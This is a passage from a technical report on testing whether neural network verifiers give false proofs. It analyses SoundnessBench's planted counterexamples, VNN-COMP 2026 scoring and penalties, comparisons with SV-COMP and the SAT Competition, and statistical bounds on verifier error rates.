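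The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, a plain feedforward network and a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it and allowed 150 seconds per instance. According to Ladner and colleagues, only some of the specifications contain a planted counterexample, and the networks use only linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs and operations that rearrange the data. More tools can therefore run the benchmark, but it could not reveal the pooling fault or Marabou's faults on tanh and attention.

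| Tool | Unsat, accepted | Sat, accepted | Penalties | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Vibecheck won the benchmark although α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples, because one penalty cancels the points from 15 correct verdicts. NNV entered the whole regular track but does not appear in the results, which by the organisers' convention means it timed out on every instance. The other five tools did not list the benchmark among their entries.

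Each of the nine penalties could be a false proof, an invalid counterexample or a false alarm, but the totals rule out most false alarms. α,β-CROWN falsified 45 instances, which leaves 15. If all 45 counterexamples passed the organisers' exact check, they would have refuted any unsat verdict on those instances, so NeuralSAT's 14 accepted proofs must be among the other 15. At most one of its eight penalties can also be among those 15, so at least seven are for instances where the property really is violated.

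On those seven, NeuralSAT either gave a false proof or submitted an invalid counterexample. Circumstantial evidence favours the second explanation. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, but the rule that a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region was new in 2026. If the planted points again lie near the corners of their regions, a small rounding error is enough to put a submitted input outside. NeuralSAT's other 86 penalties all came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, and a general fault in its bounds would probably have led to penalties on other benchmarks too. A project that wanted to rely on NeuralSAT would still have to find out which explanation is correct. The competition report's table of individual instances marks a penalty with a cross but does not give the verdict behind it, so the place to check is the result files that the organisers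 publish for each tool.

α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the regular track has the same two main possible explanations. If it was for a false proof, another tool must have found a valid counterexample on that instance, because the organisers did not use known answers for scoring.

That way of scoring works against the benchmark's purpose. If a counterexample is so well hidden that no tool finds it, cross-checking cannot refute a false proof, and a tool that gives one earns ten points. This probably did little harm in 2026. If the 14 agreed proofs are correct, there were at most 46 violations, and α,β-CROWN found 45 of them. The organisers could remove the problem by asking the proposers for the planted inputs, running the network on each, and counting each confirmed counterexample as a refutation.

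### How hidden counterexamples lose their value

A planted counterexample is hidden only from the attacks it was tested against. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that PGD and AutoAttack cannot represent future attacks. When a verifier adds an attack that finds these counterexamples, the instances become easy sat cases. The verifier still passes them, but they no longer test its bounds, and the verdict does not show the change.

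The 45 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in 2026 don't show that this has already happened, because the 2026 networks differ from those in the original tests, where it found few or none on most architectures. How a verifier finds a counterexample also matters. If its opening attack succeeds, the instance tests only the attack. If it finds the counterexample only after splitting, it has kept the branch that contains the violation. Faulty bounds might have led it to discard that branch and return unsat. The test should reward keeping the branch, but the competition table counts both cases as sat.

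SuperSimple's bounds proved 11 of the 14 properties that the other tools proved, but its PGD search found none of the 2026 counterexamples. The counterexamples were therefore still hidden from at least one ordinary PGD attack. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck must have used a stronger attack or a search guided by splitting to find the ones they did.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the hidden counterexamples against each new attack that a verifier introduces. If the attack finds too many of them, they can replace PGD with it in training and produce new networks, since the rest of the method does not depend on the attack. They have not shown that training succeeds against every stronger attack, and one that needs more computation would slow training, which already takes up to 450,000 attack steps per epoch for each network. A tester can more simply check the verifier's log, which may record whether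 the attack or the splitting found the counterexample. If the attack found it, the tester can rerun the instance with the attack switched off, which tests the bounds but no longer represents normal use of the tool.

### Tuning to a public set

Zhou and colleagues suggest that test authors can hide the planted inputs from developers, but they have published the benchmark and the code that generates it. A developer can download both and repair the verifier until it passes, fixing only the faults that these 26 networks trigger. Such repairs are still useful, as the correction to auto_LiRPA shows, but passing the benchmark afterwards is weak evidence that the verifier has no other faults.

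The competition's scoring also gives developers a reason to suppress unsat verdicts. A correct verdict earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150, so an unsat verdict raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above 15/16, or about 94%. A developer who doubts a verifier's bounds, and knows that most instances of a benchmark contain planted counterexamples, would gain by suppressing unsat verdicts on that benchmark alone. The tool would avoid penalties there and still produce false proofs elsewhere. If every instance were known to be violated, it would lose no points by doing this. With the 14 provable instances in the 2026 set, it would give up 140 points. Competitors can choose settings for their tools, and Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future editions, but nothing suggests that anyone has used this strategy.

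The best protection against verifiers tuned to known answers is to generate new instances. A tester can draw new inputs, train new networks, and keep both the networks and the planted points secret until the verifier's version is fixed. To see how reliably training hides the counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues retrained two networks that had exposed bugs, five times each. The pooling network kept 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 of its ten counterexamples hidden, and the vision transformer kept 10, 10, 8, 9 and 8. One of the ten runs was much weaker than the others, but a tester can easily make up for such a run by training a few more networks.

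A project can also train the networks with the layers and settings it uses. For the average-pooling requirement discussed earlier, this would supply violated instances that the attack does not settle first, which the hand-made cases lacked. The hand-made cases would still be needed to cover all the combinations of stride and kernel size, because training a separate network for each would take a lot of compute and, as the empty pooling network shows, might not work.

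### Authors with a verifier of their own

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition version, and Cho-Jui Hsieh, Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi co-wrote both the original benchmark and auto_LiRPA. They therefore know how the counterexamples are hidden while they develop a tool that has to find them. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples in 2026. This could reflect inside knowledge, but it also came first overall in the regular track, and Vibecheck, by a team at Stony Brook University, came close. Such overlaps are common in VNN-COMP, and the teams behind CORA and Marabou have also proposed benchmarks.

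The authors cannot easily skew the labels to suit their interests, because once they disclose a planted input, a rival can confirm the violation by running the network on it. The original benchmark also revealed faults in the authors' own work, exposing false proofs in α,β-CROWN and leading to a correction in a library that three of them had helped to write.

Benchmark authors' choice of networks is harder to check. They tend to pick layers that their own verifier supports and to think first of faults they have already met. They may leave out a layer on which their verifier is weak without noticing, and the benchmark will then not expose the fault. Publishing the planted inputs does not solve this problem. A second group would have to train new networks using the published method but a different list of layers, and it could start with the layers that the developers' own tests use least.

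## What competition cross-checking exposes and what it misses

For most VNN-COMP instances, nobody knows the correct verdict in advance, so the organisers judge a verdict mainly by comparing it with other tools' verdicts on the same instance. This reliably catches wrong sat verdicts, but it catches a wrong unsat verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### How the organisers settle a disagreement

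A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It scores zero for a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown". If one tool returns sat and another returns unsat, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. They run the network on the input that tool submitted, and if it is a valid counterexample, every tool that returned unsat loses 150 points. Otherwise, the tool that returned sat loses 150 points and the unsat verdicts stand.

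It makes sense to require evidence from a tool that reports a violation, because a counterexample is easy to check. However, a tool that returns unsat never has to provide evidence. And if a tool finds a real violation but writes a damaged counterexample file, its result can't show that another tool's unsat result is wrong.

The organisers developed this procedure over several years, and a common format for counterexamples dates only from 2022. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) explains that for the 2023 edition the organisers raised the 100-point penalty for wrong verdicts and dropped the bonus for fast tools. Under the old penalty, a developer could expect to gain points by returning unsat if they were at least 91% sure of the verdict, and the new penalty raised that threshold to 94%. Without the bonus,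 a tool also no longer gained points by skipping a slow internal check.

The 2023 rules did not cover counterexample files that lacked the network's outputs or gave wrong ones. The organisers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them, but they also published a second ranking that penalised such files. The 2024 competition left the points for right and wrong verdicts unchanged (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *VNN-COMP 2024 Report*). Since that year the competition has had a regular track, for benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and an extended track for the rest. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the input region.

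Because of these changes, penalty totals from different years are not directly comparable. A tool with unchanged code can collect more penalties under a stricter check. The number of tools that can refute a false proof also rose from seven in 2023 to thirteen in 2026. Scoring details can also affect rankings within a single year. Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative scoring scheme for 2025 under which NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place.

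The following table lists what can happen under the current rules, leaving aside borderline cases in which rounding changes the verdict.

| Property | Tool's verdict | Other tools on the same instance | Points | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violated | unsat | at least one submits a valid counterexample | −150 | yes |
| violated | unsat | all time out or return unknown | +10 | no |
| violated | unsat | all return unsat as well | +10 | no |
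| violated | unsat | one returns sat, but its counterexample is invalid or only valid with tolerance | +10 | no |
| violated | sat, valid counterexample | any | +10 | no error |
| violated | sat, invalid or missing counterexample | any | −150 | yes, though the verdict is right |
| holds | sat | any | −150 | yes |
| holds | unsat | any | +10 | no error |

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong sat verdict even if no other tool has entered the benchmark, but it earns ten points for a false proof unless a competitor refutes it.

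This weakens the penalty as a deterrent. Suppose a property is violated with probability p, and if it is, some other tool finds a valid counterexample with probability q. A tool that returns unsat then scores on average

10(1 − pq) − 150pq = 10 − 160pq

points, so the verdict pays off whenever pq is below 1/16. If the other tools find every counterexample, q is 1 and the developer needs to be about 94% sure. If they find only one in ten, returning unsat still earns two points on average when the property is as likely to be violated as not.

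The way the organisers combine the points further reduces the effect of the penalty. They scale each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, and a tool with a negative total scores zero. A tool that would have scored nothing on a benchmark anyway therefore can't lose anything there by guessing. NeuralSAT's total of −3,270 points on safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, became a score of zero. The tool's 94 penalties in the regular track lowered its overall score by about 140 points, to 1,725.5, and moved it from third place to fourth.

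In 2026, opposite verdicts on at least one instance both earned full points. The extended track included 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, 34 as unsat and 16 as sat, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. No tool was penalized. At least one of Vibecheck's counterexamples must therefore belong to an instance that α,β-CROWN reported as unsat. That counterexample was probably valid only within the output tolerance, which earns points but does not refute an unsat verdict.

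### Which instances can expose a false proof

In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 of the 3,373 instances, more than any other tool. For nearly all of the other 2,191, no tool found a counterexample, so an incorrect unsat verdict would not have been penalized.

The violated instances are also concentrated in one benchmark, SafeNLP, which supplied 662 of the 1,182 (56%). Its two networks classify sentences, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each network takes 30 numbers that represent the sentence and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. A tool could handle hundreds of these instances correctly without running its code for convolution, pooling or attention.

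Most of the counterexamples were also easy to find. SuperSimple, which searches for them using only ordinary PGD, found 1,007, including all 662 on safeNLP. These instances can expose a false proof by a tool with a weak attack, but they do little to test the bounds of a tool with a good one.

Benchmark authors influence this when they choose instances. The α,β-CROWN team made its CIFAR-100 benchmark, a set of 200 robustness properties for image classifiers, harder by removing images that its basic bounding method could verify. It kept the instances with known counterexamples, about 18% by its own count, because they might reveal unsound results. For its vision transformer benchmark, the same team instead removed images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found a counterexample.

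In 2026 no tool found a counterexample on four of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. These four, which have 484 instances in total, are vision transformers (vit_2023), an object detector, the large image classifier VGGNet16, and NN4Sys, whose networks make predictions for databases and video streaming. A program that printed unsat for every instance would have received the full score of 100 on each. It would also have scored about 73 on LinearizeNN, an aircraft taxiing benchmark with only one violated instance. Its total in the regular track, calculated from the published tables, would have been about 475, just behind nnenum and ahead of two other entrants, SobolBox and Agate.

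### The penalties of 2026

The organisers' penalty count for each tool combines false proofs, false alarms and correct sat verdicts without a valid counterexample, but readers can separate some of these using the tables for individual benchmarks.

The method compares a tool's accepted verdicts with those of tools that settled the whole benchmark. For example, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 safeNLP instances without a penalty, and both found that 418 properties hold and 662 are violated. NeuralSAT had 390 accepted unsat (property holds) verdicts, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties can be for properties that hold. At least 58 must be for violated properties, where it gave either a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

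| Tool | Penalties | Where | What the totals imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP 661, sixteen other benchmarks 294 | mostly invalid counterexamples from a known bug, but at least 14 false alarms |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | at least 65 on violated properties, cause unknown |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware classifiers 2, ACAS Xu 1, control certificates 1 | ACAS Xu penalty on a violated property, the rest open |
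| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 | probably false proofs |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | seven on violated properties, three false alarms |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN 2 | both on violated properties, probably false proofs |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 | on a violated property, cause unknown |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 | open |

Agate's record fits its developer's account of a bug that made its counterexamples invalid. For example, it received 661 penalties on safeNLP, which has 662 violated instances. But if α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, Agate also claimed at least 14 violations that do not exist, which this bug cannot explain. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in NN4Sys, and Agate received a penalty on one of them. Agate also received 15 penalties on a power system benchmark, where at most 7 properties can be violated, and 18 on cGAN, a benchmark of image generators,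 where at most 13 can be. Rounding or a second fault could explain these claims.

Invalid counterexamples are again the more likely explanation for NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP, though this is an inference. SuperSimple's simple search found every violation on this benchmark, so NeuralSAT's attack probably found many of them too. Some of the inputs it submitted may have been just outside the region, which the stricter 2026 check no longer allows. If all the penalties were for false proofs, nearly a fifth of NeuralSAT's unsat verdicts on safeNLP would have been wrong.

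The totals for nnenum are less informative. Its accepted verdicts leave 83 violated and 156 valid properties on safeNLP, so its 54 penalties could be split between the two groups in any way. Its team also changed the code between 2025 and 2026, so the new rule is not the only possible cause. Its single penalty on ACAS Xu was for an instance on which seven other tools found valid counterexamples.

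A user could tell the two errors apart from the published result files. Where a tool returned sat, the user can also run the network on the submitted input and measure how far the input lies outside the region or how far the output falls short of a violation. An input that misses the region by one rounding step points to a fault in how the tool writes its output, while an input at which the property clearly holds suggests a deeper problem.

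SuperSimple's penalties are the most suspicious. All 14 come from SAT ReLU, where it also received credit for 31 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, which is surprising because SuperSimple never splits. It may treat a bound of exactly zero as enough to exclude the constraint y₂ ≤ 0. It would then return unsat whenever its attack failed, whether or not the formula was satisfiable, which would explain both the correct verdicts and the penalties.

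All three of ACT's penalties on ACAS Xu were for instances that several other tools had proven, so ACT must have returned sat without a valid counterexample. On the benchmark for distribution shifts, which tests digit classifiers on sheared images, ACT received credit for all 64 properties that hold and for one of the eight violated ones, so its seven penalties must be for the other seven violated properties. ACT either wrongly reported that those seven properties hold or reached the right verdict on all 72 instances but submitted seven invalid counterexamples.

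### Proofs that no other tool could check

Fewer verifiers can solve the harder instances, so results on those instances get less cross-checking. If only one verifier claims to have proven a hard property and nobody finds a counterexample, the competition cannot validate the claim. Zhou and colleagues developed SoundnessBench to address this problem.

This happened with Marabou in 2023. That year's competition included a new benchmark of vision transformers, which are difficult to verify because attention multiplies one computed quantity by another and passes the results through the softmax function. Marabou reported every property as proven, and no tool found a counterexample. According to the entry lists, α,β-CROWN was the only other tool on this benchmark, so cross-checking depended on it alone.

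The verdicts were later found to be unsound. Marabou first computed bounds in the style of DeepPoly, then passed the remaining question to the commercial solver Gurobi. If Gurobi reported that no solution existed, Marabou returned unsat, but Gurobi could report this even on instances that were expected to have counterexamples. Brix and colleagues credit the α,β-CROWN team with the discovery and describe the problem in a footnote to their 2023 report, which lists Marabou in second place overall.

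A competing team that had proposed the benchmark and knew the networks well found this fault, which the scoring had not revealed. Some of Marabou's verdicts may still have been correct. On the 2026 version of the benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and no tool refuted any, so a program with unsound reasoning would probably be right on most of them. The competition evaluates only the verdicts, so a correct one earns points however the tool reached it.

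The 2026 results on vit_2023 raise a similar question. ACT, an open-source verifier from the University of New South Wales, claimed to have proven all 200 properties, each within the 100-second limit.

| Tool | Proven | Refuted | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 0 | 61.5 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 0 | 55.5 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 0 | 35.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 0 | 31.5 |
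| n2v | 20 | 0 | 10.0 |

Nobody has shown that any of ACT's verdicts are wrong. α,β-CROWN reached the same verdict on 123 of the properties, so at most 77 rest on ACT alone. Either a better method for transformers or a fault in the bounds would produce this result on a benchmark whose creators had removed the easy counterexamples.

ACT's results on other benchmarks are a reason to look more closely. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. On the CORA team's image classifiers it proved 2 of the 25 that the best tools proved, and on SAT ReLU only one of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas. It came close to the leading tools on some smaller networks, but it did not prove more than α,β-CROWN on any other benchmark. The ACT team does not mention a special technique for transformers in its description of the tool.

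However, ACT can test the soundness of its bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether each neuron's value falls within them. A value outside the bounds proves that they are wrong, even if the property holds. In the earlier pooling example with overlapping windows, the faulty verifier computed 0.5 as the largest possible sum. Setting the second input to 1 gives a sum of 1, which exposes the fault whatever threshold the property uses. It is unclear from the description whether the team applied this check to the transformers in the competition.

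One way to test ACT's claim would be to run a much stronger attack on the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN did not prove. A single valid counterexample would refute the claim, but a failed search would not confirm it. A second test would be to run ACT on the vision transformers in the original SoundnessBench, which have 20 hidden counterexamples. The 2026 version would not help, because its networks contain no attention, and ACT did not enter it.

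An unchecked claim also affects the other tools' scores. The organisers scale each benchmark to the best result, so ACT's 200 proofs reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5 and Vibecheck's from about 90 to 55.5. The first two places overall would have been the same without ACT.

Some results from the leading tools can't be cross-checked either. In a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be robust, at least two of α,β-CROWN's 27 proofs were for instances on which every other tool failed. α,β-CROWN has a longer record than ACT, but cross-checking provided no more evidence for those proofs than for ACT's. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code.

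### Correct verdicts from an unsound method

SobolBox bases its unsat verdicts on a search rather than a proof. The organisers credited it with 204 unsat verdicts in 2026, and at least 203 were probably correct, because α,β-CROWN proved the same properties.

| Benchmark | SobolBox, unsat accepted | α,β-CROWN, unsat accepted | SobolBox, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 115 | 139 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 59 | 59 | 0 |
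| TLLVerifyBench | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| cGAN | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| remaining life of aircraft parts | 1 | 45 | 0 |

On LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench, SobolBox settled every instance correctly and tied for first place. Its search works well there because the networks have at most four inputs, and only two in TLLVerifyBench, so a dense sample covers the region fairly thoroughly. On cGAN, it received credit for one more proof than α,β-CROWN.

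The two penalties on cGAN show where the method can fail. On the benchmark's 21 instances, SobolBox had nine accepted unsat verdicts and ten accepted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found twelve counterexamples. The penalties were therefore most likely for the two instances where SobolBox's search missed a counterexample. If it wrongly reported unsat on both, about 1% of its 206 unsat verdicts were wrong, compared with none of its 115 unsat verdicts on ACAS Xu.

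The ACAS Xu results alone do not reveal that SobolBox lacks a sound method, since it had fewer penalties there than ACT or nnenum. The record shows that its guesses are usually right on networks with few inputs, which is useful for finding bugs, but the guesses are not proofs.

Two tools that received no penalties, NNV and n2v, also use methods that do not always give a proof. NNV can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on a sample of inputs and estimates a range that will contain the output with a stated probability. Its developers say that this scales better to large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees. Their second tool, n2v, offers a similar method. The organisers credited NNV with 1,028 unsat verdicts and n2v with 632, but the result tables do not distinguish proofs from probabilistic verdicts. A project relying on either tool would have to find out which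 method the tool used on each benchmark.

### What other competitions require

SV-COMP, the yearly competition for programs that verify ordinary software, relies less on disagreements between tools. Each task pairs a program and a property with an expected verdict, which the organisers compare with the tool's answer. A tool can therefore lose points for a false proof even if every other tool times out. SV-COMP also penalises false proofs twice as heavily as false alarms. Its traditional scoring deducts 32 points for a false proof and 16 for a false alarm, and awards 2 for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported bug. Each penalty is 16 times the corresponding reward, close to VNN-COMP's ratio of 15 to 1.

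Expected verdicts are only as reliable as the people and tools that supply them. Someone who writes a small test program may know the correct verdict by construction, but the expected verdict for a large program may depend on earlier analyses. If VNN-COMP had required an expected verdict for each vision transformer instance in 2023, the benchmark's creators could not have provided one for the hardest instances.

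SV-COMP therefore also asks tools for witnesses. A witness for a bug describes how to reach the error. A witness for a proof, called a correctness witness, contains facts that help another program repeat the proof, such as a relation between variables that stays true each time a loop runs. A separate program called a validator then tries to confirm the result. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports that the organisers cut the processor time allowed for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5. A shorter limit favours witnesses that make the proof substantially easier to repeat.

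Validators can also contain errors, and a known-answer suite can test them as well as verifiers. In 2026 the SV-COMP organisers added 17 handcrafted validation tasks with witnesses for programs that never terminate. A validator can't confirm such a witness by running the program, because no finite run shows that the program will continue forever. However, many validators are complex verifiers, so a confirmed witness is weaker evidence than a proof checked by a small program.

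In the SAT Competition, which tests programs that solve logical formulas, a solver that claims a formula is satisfiable supplies a satisfying assignment. In the main track, a solver that claims a formula is unsatisfiable must supply a proof. Another program checks the proof, so the organisers need neither an expected verdict nor a second solver.

The four-clause formula from the SAT ReLU example has a very short proof of this type. The clauses are "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The solver writes one new clause, "a", and then the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction.

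1. To check the clause "a", the checker assumes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false. This is impossible, so a must be true.
2. To check the empty clause, the checker uses the fact that a is true. The third clause then forces b to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. No assignment is left.

The checker only follows consequences that each clause forces and never has to guess a value, so it can be much simpler than the solver. A false proof fails at the first step that does not follow. For example, if the last clause were missing, setting a to true would force b to be true and produce no contradiction, so the checker would reject the empty clause. Proofs for difficult formulas can be enormous, and the organisers have to allow considerable time for checking them.

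The proofs that some neural network verifiers can write, described earlier, would provide similar evidence. The checker would have to check each branch and verify that the branches cover the whole region. This is less work than finding the tree of branches, since the checker does not have to decide where to split. But unlike a logical proof, which contains only true and false values, a proof about a network contains real numbers, so the checker has to calculate exactly or control every rounding error. Nonlinear operations such as softmax also need more than the linear argument that suffices for a ReLU network.

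### The organisers' plans

Ladner and colleagues intend to make the evaluation of soundness more rigorous. One step they will explore is using known answers as ground truth, which would suit SAT ReLU and the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

In 2026 those two benchmarks made up 160 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, less than 5%. Known answers there would expose faults that also affect other networks, but they would not show whether ACT's proofs on the vision transformers are correct.

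The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs of unsat verdicts, which could settle such claims directly. Some of the research the organisers cite comes from the teams behind Marabou and NeuralSAT, so some entrants already have experience producing proofs. Other tools would need major changes. Many of the leading ones compute bounds for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor, often in single precision, and would have to save enough information for a slower, more rigorous checker to repeat the result.

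The organisers could start by requesting a proof only when one tool returns unsat and all the others fail. This would require proofs for the hardest verdicts and let tools continue to run without proof production on the rest. But it would miss instances where several tools make the same mistake, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with average pooling.

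## How much a passed test suite shows

If a verifier gives no false proofs on a test suite, a tester can calculate how high its false-proof rate could still be. This calculation assumes that the test instances are independent, but they usually are not.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Let p be the probability that the verifier returns unsat on a violated instance drawn at random from some source. If the tester draws n such instances independently, the probability of seeing no false proof is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

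p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a verifier's true error rate were higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n independently drawn tests. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n.

| Violated instances without a false proof | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50, as in SAT ReLU | 5.8% |
| 206, as in SoundnessBench | 1.4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

SoundnessBench has about eight hidden counterexamples per network, so a tester would have to train almost 380 networks to reach 0.1% with the same method. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, running the verifier could take 83 hours.

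Only violated instances count towards n. For the bounding code, n includes only the violated instances that the opening attack misses. If the attack solves all 50 satisfiable formulas in SAT ReLU, the 5.8% still applies to the whole tool on similar formulas, but n is zero for the bounding code.

Timeouts can also make a result with no wrong verdicts look better than it is. PyRAT reached no verdict on the 186 violated SoundnessBench instances it could read, yet it would get an upper bound of 1.6% on its error rate, the same as a program that always returned unknown.

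An engineer who receives an unsat verdict wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is not the same as p. Suppose a project has 1,000 properties, of which 900 hold and 100 are violated in ways that the attack misses. If p is 1.4% and the verifier proves 80% of the properties that hold, the project gets 720 correct proofs and between one and two false ones, so about 0.2% of the unsat verdicts are wrong. If the verifier proves only 10% of the properties that hold, with the same p, the project gets 90 correct proofs, and about 1.5% of the unsat verdicts are wrong.

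### Why instances from one network count as little more than one

In the results of Zhou and colleagues, a verifier tended to fail on all of a network's hidden counterexamples or on none. They ran seven verifier configurations, and 25 of their networks have at least one hidden counterexample, which gives 171 pairs of configuration and network that the tools could read. In 160 of these pairs, the verifier produced no false proof. Four of the other 11 involve a network with only one hidden counterexample, so a partial failure was impossible. In the remaining seven, the verifier failed on every instance in four pairs, and on nine out of ten, six out of nine and three out of nine in the other three.

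This happens because a fault is usually specific to one layer type or option. If Zhou and colleagues had left average pooling out of their benchmark, α,β-CROWN would have passed all 186 remaining instances, giving a bound of 1.6%. Its neuron-splitting configuration gave ten false proofs on the 20 pooling instances.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

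where m is the average number of instances per cluster and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With 206 instances on 25 networks, m is about 8.2. If ρ is 0.8, the 206 instances are worth about 30 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.4% to 9.4%. If ρ is 1, only the number of clusters matters.

| What counts as one observation | n | 95% upper bound |
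|---|---|---|
| violated instance | 206 | 1.4% |
| network | 25 | 11.3% |
| architecture | 9 | 28.3% |

Even the last row overstates the evidence, because the formula assumes a random sample and Zhou and colleagues chose the nine architectures themselves. None of them contains max pooling, for example, so testing a thousand more networks with these architectures would add no evidence about max pooling.

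A project can learn more from its tests by fixing the configuration first and then testing each part of it separately. Bringing the bound below 5% for each of twelve layer types takes 59 violated instances per type, or 708 in all, preferably spread over many networks.

The verifier's settings are also part of the configuration, and a clean result with one set of options is weak evidence about another. Different settings can activate different code. For instance, the faulty "or" that Troxell and colleagues found appeared only when an optional early step was switched on. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, points out that competitors see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools to them, while practitioners typically use the default settings. He therefore tested eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers.

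An error rate averaged over several tools can hide the same kind of clustering and mislead someone who uses only one of them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that 3% of all results were incorrect. But 121 of CBMC's 492 definite verdicts, about a quarter, were false alarms, while none of CPAChecker's 37 was wrong.

### Tools that share code

A project might run the suite on two verifiers and require both to prove a property. If each gives a false proof on 1% of violated instances, and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.01% of them. If half of each tool's false proofs come from a library they share, both will be wrong on at least 0.5%, fifty times as often.

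Several entrants in the 2026 competition overlap in this way. SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. According to the tool descriptions in Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck can all call the solver Gurobi. Bright has its own code for bounds but implements published methods that α,β-CROWN also uses, so an error in the theory could affect both. The team behind NNV also wrote its successor, n2v, in another programming language, and may have carried a misunderstanding from NNV into n2v.

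Vibecheck's independence from older verifiers is harder to judge. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It may share little code with older verifiers, but it includes an optimisation technique in the style of α-CROWN, and the assistant may have learned from other verifiers' public code.

König notes that the report on the 2022 competition does not show whether the tools' results are correlated. He compared which instances each tool solved and found that the best tools complement each other. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other did not. This does not show that their errors are independent. To test that, someone would have to compare their wrong verdicts on instances with known answers.

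### How large a fault the hidden counterexamples expose

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. They used four small networks, each with one convolutional layer, that have 36 hidden counterexamples in total, and set both verifiers to split the input region. One fault shrank the input region and the bounds on the intermediate layers towards their values at the centre. The other randomly discarded a share of the new subproblems at every round of splitting. For each network, they searched for the smallest fault that produced a false proof on at least one instance and the smallest that produced one on every instance.

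In each cell below, the first figure is for α,β-CROWN and the second for NeuralSAT.

| ε | Input channels | Shrinkage, first false proof | Shrinkage, all false | Share discarded, first false proof | Share discarded, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 28%, 27% | 62%, 33% | 39%, 40% | 43%, 42% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 50%, 48% | 75%, 62% | 44%, 44% | 44%, 46% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27%, 26% | 55%, 31% | 38%, 39% | 40%, 41% |
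| 0.5 | 3 | 36%, 35% | 39%, 38% | 45%, 44% | 46%, 44% |

The benchmark can reveal seeded faults, as Zhou and colleagues conclude from this, but only very large ones. A verifier that skipped the outer fifth of the region, or discarded a third of its subproblems, would have passed on all four networks.

The bounds were probably still too loose to prove anything about the smaller region within 100 seconds, so the verifier timed out and the fault did not affect the verdict. The location of the counterexamples does not explain this, because the planted points lie so close to the edge that shrinking the region by more than 2% already excludes them. In the earlier network with a narrow dip, a 5% fault was enough to change the verdict because the rest of the region was easy to prove.

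A rough calculation gives a similar explanation for the discarded subproblems. Suppose each split creates two subproblems, the fault discards a share β of them, and the bounds settle a share c of the rest. On average, each open subproblem then leaves

2(1 − β)(1 − c)

open ones. If this number is above one, the tree keeps growing until time runs out. If it is below one, the tree dies out and the verifier returns unsat, whether or not the property holds. The change comes at β = 50% if c is zero, and at about 41% if c is 15%. The measured thresholds, from 38% to 46%, fit this picture. By the time the tests exposed the fault, the verifier was probably close to "proving" almost any property of these networks.

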